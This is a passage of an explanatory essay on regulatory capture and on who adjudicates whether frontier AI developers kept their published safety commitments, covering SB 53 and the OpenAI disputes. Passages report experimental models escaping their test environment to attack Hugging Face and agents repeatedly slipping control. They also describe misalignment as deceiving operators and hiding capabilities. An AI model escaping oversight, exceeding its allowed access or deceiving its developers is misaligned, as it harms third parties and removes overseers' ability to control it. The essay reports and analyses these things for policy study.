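# Regulatory capture and the bodies that judge AI developers' safety commitments

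## What it means to declare an AI developer in breach

Regulatory capture is the process by which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the firms it oversees. Most of the classic work on it concerns agencies that write rules or set prices for whole industries. Judging whether a particular AI developer kept its safety promises is a narrower job. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish promises about how they will handle dangerous models, and authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to give such promises legal force. An adjudicator is the person or body, public or private, with the authority to decide whether a developer kept its promises. A breach finding is the adjudicator's formal decision that the developer did not.

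A developer makes its promises in a safety framework, a published document listing the dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework, which covers risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" in any area before putting safeguards in place. Because the promised response depends on the test results, a developer can break its promise by skipping the test or fudging the result, as well as by failing to act on an honest result.

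### How a promise becomes enforceable

A safety framework is not binding by itself. A developer that ignores it risks little more than bad press unless a statute, contract or bond imposes other consequences.

A California statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and "frontier" means having trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. The developer sets the thresholds. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts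 them to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

A developer can promise in a contract with a customer, an insurer or a government buyer that it will follow its safety framework, and the parties can name a court or an arbitrator to decide disputes. Normally only the parties can enforce such a promise, and they can waive it or settle privately. A bystander endangered by a breach usually has no claim.

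A bond is money that the developer deposits in advance and loses if the adjudicator finds a breach. Mining companies post such bonds to cover the cost of restoring land. Bonds for AI safety commitments are still mostly an idea, but a useful one to consider because there is no fine to collect, so the penalty depends only on the finding. If the bond is B and the probability that a real breach leads to a finding is q, the developer's expected loss from breaking its promise is q × B. A $200 million bond with a 5 percent chance of a finding therefore deters no more than a $10 million bond with a certain finding. A developer that can lower q has little reason to negotiate a smaller B, and the same is true of fines.

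However a commitment becomes binding, someone ends up judging a single firm's past conduct, which differs from writing rules for an industry. A rule-writer typically publishes a draft, hears from rivals and the public, and decides what everyone must do from now on. An adjudicator works from one company's records, many of them confidential. The burden of an adverse decision falls almost entirely on that company, while the benefit of a correct one is spread thinly over the public. Rivals that would have joined a fight over a rule may stay out, or quietly hope the accused wins because their own frameworks contain similar wording. Adjudication has some defences that rulemaking lacks. The adjudicator applies a fixed text and usually must give reasons, and its decisions can usually be appealed.

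Under SB 53, each developer sets its own rules in a framework, so interpreting the framework comes close to rewriting it. If a judge accepts a narrow reading in one case, every other developer learns how to word its own framework to get the same reading.

### Five stages and two kinds of error

A breach case passes through five stages, whatever the legal route.

1. Complaint or trigger: an outside group, an employee or a reportable accident brings the conduct to the adjudicator's attention.
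2. Evidence: the adjudicator collects test results, logs and internal messages, most of which the developer holds.
3. Interpretation: the adjudicator works out what the commitment required in the circumstances.
4. Finding: the adjudicator applies the commitment to the facts and declares a breach, declares that there was none, or lets the matter lie.
5. Penalty and appeal: a fine, an order or the loss of a bond follows, and the developer may contest it.

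In practice the stages overlap. Which evidence is relevant depends on how one reads the commitment, and investigators often settle on a reading before they know what evidence to ask for. A case can also end early, and nobody has to publish reasons for not following up a complaint.

Two kinds of error can come out at the other end. A missed breach is a decision, or a failure to decide, that leaves a real breach undeclared. A false breach is a finding against a developer that kept its commitment. No adjudicator can drive both to zero with imperfect evidence, so the question is how to trade them off, and a little arithmetic makes the trade explicit. Let M be the cost of a missed breach and F the cost of a false one, and let p be the adjudicator's probability, given the evidence, that a breach occurred. Declaring a breach carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and declining to carries p × M.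 Declaring is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false finding of breach is as harmful as a missed breach, the threshold for declaring a breach is a probability of 50 percent, roughly the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If a missed breach is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 10 percent. If the adjudicator *feels* that a false finding is nine times as harmful, perhaps because the developer would fight it for years, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Two adjudicators who weigh the errors differently could therefore read the same file, agree that the probability of breach is 60 percent, and honestly reach opposite decisions.

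A false finding of breach is also more visible than a missed breach, because the developer it harms has lawyers and a press office to dispute it. A missed breach may have no identifiable victim until something goes wrong, and even then the harm can be hard to link to the broken commitment.

### Who can make the finding now

In California, only the attorney general, currently Rob Bonta, may bring a case against a developer, and a court makes the formal finding of breach. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. The penalty applies to a developer's failure to follow its own framework, as well as to missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements.

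That split makes missed breaches more likely than false findings of breach. In California, a false finding requires the attorney general to bring a bad case and a judge to accept it. But if the attorney general does nothing, a real breach can go undeclared, because watchdog groups cannot sue under the Act themselves.

That office receives less evidence than it would have under early drafts of the bill. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. The remaining evidence comes mostly from developers themselves. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within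 15 days, and must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The Act also protects employees who report violations to the attorney general from retaliation. The public sees little of this evidence, because the Act exempts the incident reports, the risk assessments and the employee reports from California's public records law. Outside complainants have to rely on what the developer publishes, whether voluntarily or because it is required to.

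New York and Illinois followed California's model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York and Illinois laws as having stronger requirements than California's. New York's RAISE Act lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so New York has not been able to enforce it.

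The European Commission has by far the strongest enforcement powers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and several large developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to writing a safety framework and following it. Legally, a breach is of the Act, and the framework helps show whether the company met its duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to fix or withdraw one, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. The Commission chooses which cases to pursue, investigates them and decides them, and the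 EU's courts review its decisions afterwards. Some proposals would add new judges, such as an industry standards authority, licensed private verifiers or evaluators embedded in the companies.

Public reporting up to early December 2026 contains no finding by any of these authorities that a frontier developer was in breach. The European record is the hardest to assess from outside, because the Commission can ask questions and press for changes without announcing it.

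California has come closest, though indirectly. In July 2026, experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, even though it looks like the kind of event a frontier safety law exists for. Under the statute, an incident counts if someone dies or is injured, or if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It can also count if a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. A break-in at another company may meet none of these conditions. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and, The Next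 Web reported, later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena in late September and sued on November 16. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but does not mention SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds very much like breach of a safety commitment. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, though OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues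 OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, stage by stage

The clearest test of SB 53's central duty, that a developer follow its own framework, came earlier and did not involve an accident. In early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, said only that the company was treating the model as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached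 that threshold.

The trigger was a complaint from the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's allegation that a High rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

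OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the safeguards, without claiming that they were in place. It read the framework as requiring them only for a model that combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

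The outcome here would depend mostly on the interpretation stage, where a court would have respectable arguments on both sides. Under contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI drafted all of these. Excusing developers for ambiguity would also reward vague drafting. But courts hesitate to punish anyone under a rule whose meaning was uncertain, and a harsh reading would encourage developers to promise less next time, which SB 53 largely leaves them free to do.

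The Midas Project also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The Act gives this argument some support, because a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the system card narrowed the commitment, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and justify the change, but not if the card only explained what the framework had always meant. Deciding which the card did requires evidence of how OpenAI understood the framework before February, and the obvious sources are drafts and internal messages.

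Even if a ruling favored OpenAI on the wording, someone would still have to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its claim that it did on "proxy evaluations", confirmed by internal experts including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the trait. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is some evidence of long-range autonomy, but a benchmark ranking compares a model with its rivals, while the framework sets an absolute threshold. The public record does not settle whether the model passes that threshold, so an adjudicator would need the test results and the advisory group's reasoning, both of which OpenAI holds.

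The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, it has announced no decision on the complaint. Prosecutors have good reasons for such a policy, including fairness to a company that may have done nothing wrong. But outsiders cannot tell whether the office is still investigating, has quietly cleared OpenAI, or never read the complaint. Nor can they tell from the silence whether the office has avoided a false finding of breach, as OpenAI's account of its framework would imply, or missed a real breach, as the Midas Project's would.

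If the case had reached a penalty, it would probably have been small, since the maximum for one release that breached one commitment was $1 million. Ambiguity might have reduced it further, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. SB 53's good-faith exemption would have been of limited help to OpenAI. It protects reasonable statements about compliance, such as the company's public assurance that it was following the law, but it applies only to the rule against false statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

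The disputed safeguard came up again in July, after the Hugging Face attack, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. It is impossible to say whether a ruling in February would have affected the July incident.

In September the Midas Project brought a second set of allegations, which depend much less on contested wording. In May OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new legal requirements. It committed the company to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026)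 found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted by release, or $12 million if it counted by missing tier.

Anyone can see without a subpoena that a published table is missing, so establishing the evidence takes little work. OpenAI's reply disputes which document matters. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer text explains how its practices line up with particular regulations. It had assessed Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, the top level. But the Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had brought to attention. Bonta's office has announced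 no finding on this complaint either. A court that took it up would have to decide whether a developer with two frameworks can satisfy the law by following the one it prefers.

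## What counts as capture and what only looks like it

Capture could explain California's silence on the Midas Project's first complaint, but so could a weak case or a short-staffed office. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of capture that rules some cases out. Li (2023) writes in *Regulatory capture's third face of power* that social scientists have struggled both to define the processes behind capture and to identify them empirically.

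### Definitions old and new

In 1955 the American political scientist Marver Bernstein described regulatory agencies as having a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of drug cost regulation in Britain, summarizes the idea. Government sets up an agency after a disaster, and the agency at first regulates zealously and at arm's length from the industry. Years of meetings, lobbying and people changing jobs between the two then weaken it, until it regulates mainly in the industry's commercial interest.

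The idea of regulatory capture predates the theory. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

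Bernstein's life-cycle account concerns whole agencies over many years, so it explains little about a new adjudicator. California's law has been in force for eleven months. If the state treated the first developer to come before it leniently, Bernstein's account would not explain why, because it predicts that young agencies will be zealous.

Dal Bó's (2006) review of the economic literature, *Regulatory Capture*, gives the term two senses. In the broad sense, which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*, capture is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Neither sense fits a breach adjudicator well. The broad sense includes a developer that wins its case with honest evidence, since that developer is also a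 special interest affecting what the state does. The narrow sense, read literally, excludes nearly every case of interest here, because frontier developers compete with one another and an arbitrator or private verifier is not a state agency. Dal Bó's review emphasizes utilities, where a single monopoly often faces a single agency.

Carpenter and Moss set a higher bar. For them, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

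1. set out a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted with intent to produce the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is hard to define. Engstrom (2013) objects that the usual definition of capture presupposes a view of the public interest, so every claim of capture depends on a difficult counterfactual. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose between the repeated votes of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics as the measure of the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more workable benchmark, the intent of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That suits a breach adjudicator, who has a text to apply. But under SB 53 the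 developer wrote most of the text, so an adjudicator could faithfully enforce a weak promise and do the public little good.

The word "repeatedly" also matters. A single decision cannot be capture on this definition, though it can be evidence of it.

Intent is the most contested requirement. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs and behavior into line with those of the firms they oversee. This can happen without anyone at the firm planning it. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if firms set out to produce it. They accept that this standard may miss some real capture because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Their rule is sensible for scholars making accusations, but someone designing an adjudicator wants to know whether its decisions have drifted,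 even if nobody intended it. For that purpose, capture can be defined without intent, as a lasting shift in a public-serving body's decisions toward the interests of those it oversees, caused by their influence.

### How strong, and where

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Capture is strong if the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it wholesale. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of regulation, K its costs and C the loss due to capture. If regulation has only to break even, capture is strong when

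B − K − C < 0.

Suppose an adjudicator prevents $100 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $30 million. Capture that wastes $40 million of the benefit is weak, because the public is still $30 million ahead. Capture that wastes $80 million is strong, because the public is $10 million worse off than with no adjudicator. An adjudicator that clears every developer regardless of the evidence is also strongly captured, because it deters nothing and still costs $30 million. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most agencies have the weak kind, which calls for repair.

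Capture can also be classified by where it occurs. Lodge (2014), in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, highlights Carpenter's distinction between statutory capture, which lies in the law an agency works under, and agency capture, which lies in the agency's own behavior. California's 2018 consumer privacy law, as Dickinson describes it, may be a case of statutory capture. Legislators rushed it through to head off a ballot initiative, using some language from lobbyists and industry insiders, and its exceptions suited the industry. Dickinson grants that the law still expanded users' rights, which would make any capture weak, and he does not claim that the voters' version would have been good policy. The law therefore departed from the public interest if that means what voters wanted, but he has not shown that it did if that means public welfare.

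If developers got legislators to drop the independent audits from SB 53 and cut its maximum penalty to $1 million, against the public interest, that would be statutory capture. An attorney general who then sought only $1 million would be obeying the law, so an inquiry into that office would find nothing wrong.

The older theorists, above all the economist George Stigler, worried about industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. An adjudicator under corrosive capture would miss breaches, while one captured in the older sense might wrongly find a small rival in breach.

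### Lookalikes

Bribery can occur without capture. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts. But as Wallach recounts in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the researcher Christopher Carrigan found a broad public consensus behind the agency's preference for energy production. The agency's policy might well have been the same without the bribes.

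An incompetent adjudicator's mistakes aren't meant to benefit anyone, but they can still favor the developer. An official who clears the developer whenever the evidence is confusing will miss real breaches more often than they find false ones, even without outside influence.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, extends the term to cover underfunding. It calls the co-opting of regulators "old capture" and uses "new capture" for cases where willing regulators cannot do their jobs because of budget cuts and cumbersome procedure. If industry lobbied for the cuts, the capture is in the legislature, and otherwise the office is just underfunded. The center distinguishes the two forms because they need different remedies, which seems a good reason not to call both capture. A ban on industry jobs is meant to keep adjudicators from favoring industry, while an office that cannot afford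 investigators needs more money.

An adjudicator is not captured if it gives a developer the benefit of the doubt because the law requires it, as SB 53 does for reasonable statements made in good faith. Deference to expertise is harder to classify. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators pursuing the public interest still seem to favor industry on complex matters, because they need its specialized information. The result can be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

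Control by politicians is also easily mistaken for capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the US mine safety agency affected its enforcement beyond any influence from industry. Wallach quotes their phrase for this, "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". In such cases, the leniency reflects the voters' choice of government. But industry can also work through politicians. The legal scholar Bagley told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that capture theory originally had three actors: the agency, the industry and the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the agency. If a developer's lobbying leads a minister to call off an investigation, the developer is still the cause, even though the adjudicator yielded to a politician. A government that shields a developer for its own reasons is a separate problem.

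### Why outcomes do not settle it

Stigler held that researchers should infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers treated the decision as a classic case of capture by existing stations. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the historical record that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose spectrum. Broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture here at "essentially zero". Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists other innocent reasons why decisions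 match an industry's wishes, including ordinary representation of its views and overlap between its interests and the public's.

Developers can settle the breach cases they expect to lose, or quietly fix the problem, which leaves the adjudicator with the cases they expect to win. Even an impartial adjudicator could then clear 90 percent of the developers it judges.

Carpenter's 2004 paper *Protection without Capture* makes the general point formally, by modeling a regulator that approves products such as new drugs. The regulator starts out unsure how good a product is and learns from test results. At each moment it can approve or wait. Waiting brings more information, but also pressure from people who want the product. Approval is hard to undo, and the regulator's reputation suffers if the product proves dangerous, so it waits until its estimate is favorable and certain enough to justify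 the risk. Moss and Carpenter report that large firms can gain an advantage even though this regulator wants nothing from industry.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the regulator approves a product once it is 95 percent sure that the benefits exceed the harms. Two firms submit equally good products. Each trial gives a noisy reading of net benefit, averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 3, so after n trials the uncertainty about the average is 3/√n. To be 95 percent sure, the regulator needs

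1 ≥ 1.645 × 3/√n,

which first holds at n = 25. The newcomer must supply all 25 trials. If the established firm's record with similar products is worth 15 trials, it needs only 10 more.

This regulator looks worse because it cares about its reputation. A regulator that cared less and settled for being 75 percent sure would ask the newcomer for 5 trials and the established firm for none, a gap of 5. The careful regulator's gap is 15, so a critic who measured capture by the extra burden on newcomers would wrongly conclude that it was the more captured of the two.

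The same thing can happen with a breach finding. Suppose an adjudicator has identical evidence about two developers, and that evidence is four times as likely to appear if a developer broke its promise as if it kept it. Before seeing the evidence, the adjudicator estimates from experience that the chance of a breach is 10 percent for an established developer and 30 percent for a newcomer. The evidence raises those figures to about 31 and 63 percent. If the threshold for a finding is 50 percent, the adjudicator clears the established developer and finds the newcomer in breach.

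This excuse holds only if the track record is reliable evidence. A drug company's older products have been through trials and years of use, but a developer with no breach findings against it may never have been investigated. An adjudicator who is reassured by that clean record is more likely to miss new breaches because earlier ones were missed.

### Evidence that could tell the difference

The ideal test for capture would compare the adjudicator's decisions with those of someone who sees the same files but whom the developer cannot influence. A rough substitute is to give closed files, with the names removed, to a panel that has no ties to the industry. If the panel finds a breach in 12 of 40 files and the adjudicator found one in only 4, the reason might be capture, or it might only be that the panel worries less about wrongly finding a breach. The panel also sees only what the adjudicator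 collected, so it would miss any influence the developer had over what went into the file.

Assigning cases to judges by lottery gives a cleaner comparison, because each judge then gets cases of about the same strength on average, and any lasting gap in their rulings has to come from the judges. Suppose judges with ties to the industry clear the developer in 70 of 100 cases and judges without ties do so in 50 of 100. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it would often produce 7 out of 10 against 5 out of 10, and there have not yet been even ten public rulings on frontier AI. Even a gap too large to be chance might not show capture, because judges who came from industry may understand the evidence better than their colleagues do.

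A change in incentives can help resolve that doubt. Suppose a new rule bars some adjudicators, but not others, from working for developers for five years after leaving office. The share of developers cleared by adjudicators under the rule falls from 70 to 55 percent, while the share cleared by the others falls from 60 to 58 percent. If both shares would have fallen equally without the rule, then the rule accounts for 13 of the 15 points, and the prospect of jobs had been tilting decisions. Proving that developers intended this would still take internal messages or testimony. In his ProMarket essay, Carpenter says courts are ill suited to that kind of inquiry. He thinks government inspectors general have the right investigative tools but worries that they are already too busy.

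### Three adjudicators clear the same developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises a safeguard for any model with "significant autonomy" and then releases a model without it. Three public officials, Ames, Burke and Cole, separately review a complaint about the release, and all three clear the developer. Ames finds the phrase ambiguous and in good faith adopts the developer's reading. Burke never sees the test logs and will not find a breach without them. Cole thinks the developer probably broke its promise but clears it anyway, hoping to work there.

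| Definition | Ames: ambiguous clause | Burke: no logs | Cole: hopes for a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | No | Only if years of contact wore down the demand for logs | Only as part of a long decline |
| Dal Bó, broad | Yes, if the developer's arguments swayed the reading | Yes, if the developer held the logs back | Yes |
| Dal Bó, narrow (taking "monopolies" to mean any regulated firms) | No | Yes, if the developer held the logs back | Only if the developer dangled the job |
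| Carpenter and Moss | No | Only if the developer withheld logs deliberately and repeatedly | Only if the developer encouraged the hope, over repeated decisions |
| Lasting shift caused by influence | No | Only if the developer's influence keeps logs out of case after case | Yes, if the hope tilts a run of decisions |

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, Cole may be dishonest but not captured, although most people would call Cole captured. The definition requires both intent and action by the industry, and both are missing if the developer did nothing to encourage Cole's hope. Whether Burke was captured depends on why the logs were missing. The developer may have hidden them or never kept them, the legislature may have given Burke no power to demand them, or Burke may not have asked.

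Outsiders see only that all three adjudicators found no breach. Published reasons would expose the gap in Burke's file, but Cole can give the same reasons as Ames. Outsiders will notice if Cole later joins the developer, but that may be years afterwards, and honest adjudicators take such jobs too. A better test is to compare how Ames and Cole read similar wording in other cases. Ames should read it the same way for a developer that is not hiring.

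### The charge that nobody can disprove

Wallach complains that the concept of capture ends arguments without settling them. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to show why its policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests, knowingly or not. Susan Webb Yackee's *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) tries to define capture clearly and provide a way to identify it. Her test infers capture largely from an industry's sustained, disproportionate involvement in rulemaking and consistent influence over the result. Wallach objects that the same data would appear if businesses had simply won the argument.

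The same tobacco law can serve as an example of capture or of its defeat. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar presents the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, and the 2009 statute that followed, as a victory over industry influence. Wallach replies that Philip Morris lobbied for such regulation in the 2000s, and that it is easy to see this as a way to keep out upstart competitors. Judge Richard Posner has suggested retiring the term "capture" altogether.

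Carpenter and Moss answer with their standard of evidence. A claim that specifies a public interest, a shift in policy and an action by industry can fail on any of the three, as the claim about the radio commission did. The drawback is that hardly any claim meets the standard. They consider the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline business, the closest to full proof, but even there they find the evidence of industry's intent and action elusive.

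The objection that capture claims cannot be disproved is strong against bare accusations but much weaker against specific ones. "This adjudicator is captured" is almost impossible to disprove, but anyone with the case records could test the claim that adjudicators who later join a developer clear it more often than colleagues who were assigned cases by the same lottery.

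## Stigler's demand theory and why developers might want an adjudicator

A developer that expects an adjudicator to treat it gently, or to treat its rivals harshly, has reason to help create one. George Stigler based a theory of regulation on motives like these. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then gets most of the benefit from how the regulation is designed and run. He knew that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurts the regulated, but he thought such cases exceptional. His theory treats regulation as a product that politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes and money.

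### What an industry can get from the state

The state has the power to coerce, which even the richest company lacks. Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from that power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from the state is a subsidy. US airlines had collected $1.5 billion in air mail payments by 1968, sometimes without carrying any mail. But a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, so an industry with political power will usually prefer that the state restrict entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes for its product or encourage complements to it. In Stigler's example, butter producers want less margarine and more bread. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices, because even firms that are safe from newcomers can undercut one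 another.

US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although by Stigler's estimate $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied refiners just as well. He argues that existing refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

Politics also changes how an industry divides its gains. In an ordinary market a firm's influence depends on its size, but in politics small firms have extra influence because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. The original oil import quotas let the smallest refiners import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

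### Three companies against 100 million people

Stigler thought democracies often accept regulations that cost the public more than they give the industry, because of how people vote. Elections are rare and cover every issue at once, so most voters never learn about a policy that costs them a few dollars. A legislator who refuses ten industries their favors will face an opponent backed by all ten, and cannot count on voters to notice any of the refusals.

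Suppose a lenient rule on safety testing is worth $200 million to each of three AI developers, mainly because they can release models sooner, and costs 100 million people $10 each in added risk. The developers gain $600 million and the public loses $1 billion, a net loss of $400 million. Suppose also that a $30 million campaign can move the chance of the rule passing by 20 percentage points in either direction. That shift is worth $40 million to each developer (20 percent of $200 million), so any one of them would profit from the campaign even if it paid the whole bill.

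A campaign against the rule would be a much better bargain, since it would save the public an expected $200 million for the same $30 million. But each person's share of the saving is $2, and they would get it whether or not they contributed their 30 cents. Just finding out about the rule would take more than $2 worth of most people's time.

The number of developers matters too. If 30 developers shared the $600 million equally, the campaign would be worth only $4 million to each, and none would pay for it alone. Stigler conjectured that more concentrated industries can put more resources into campaigning for legislation, and frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies.

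In return, a political party gets the votes an industry can rally and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. AI interests already spend money on elections. Stigler suspected that legislators also collect payment through their private businesses. He thought this might explain why so many are lawyers, since any company can plausibly hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

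### Trucks, barbers and the evidence

Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every US state had by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were good. Each factor was correlated with weight limits in the direction he predicted. Together they explained about half of the variation among states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' influence was clearest in Texas and Louisiana. Those states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

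In his other test, Stigler examined when states first licensed 11 occupations, including barbers and embalmers. A license keeps competitors out, so he expected an occupation to get one earlier in states where it had more political strength. He measured that strength by the occupation's share of the workforce and the proportion of its members living in large cities, where they could organize more easily. Nine of the 22 results were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but Stigler conceded that the findings were not robust. He also found that licensed occupations had higher incomes than unlicensed ones and that their members less often worked for businesses, which would have had reason to resist licensing.

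Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that both tests have innocent explanations. Long rail hauls may indicate a sparse population, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people where fewer people live. Licensing can protect customers who cannot judge quality, and it does the most good where there are many practitioners and many customers. A legislature that cared only about the public might therefore have passed much the same laws.

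Carrigan and Coglianese also think Stigler's language exaggerates the power of business. If industries use regulation to keep out competitors, it is hard to explain why the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The country also adopted new environmental and consumer rules despite industry's opposition.

Their remaining criticisms matter more for an adjudicator. Stigler made little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who carry out their laws, and he assumed that officials pursue only their own narrow interests, although some believe in their agency's mission. An appointed adjudicator also doesn't have to win elections. The theory therefore better explains why a legislature might create a lenient adjudicator than why that adjudicator would clear a particular developer. Stigler suggested rewarding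 commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry, a remedy that applies to both cases.

### Politicians with more than one customer

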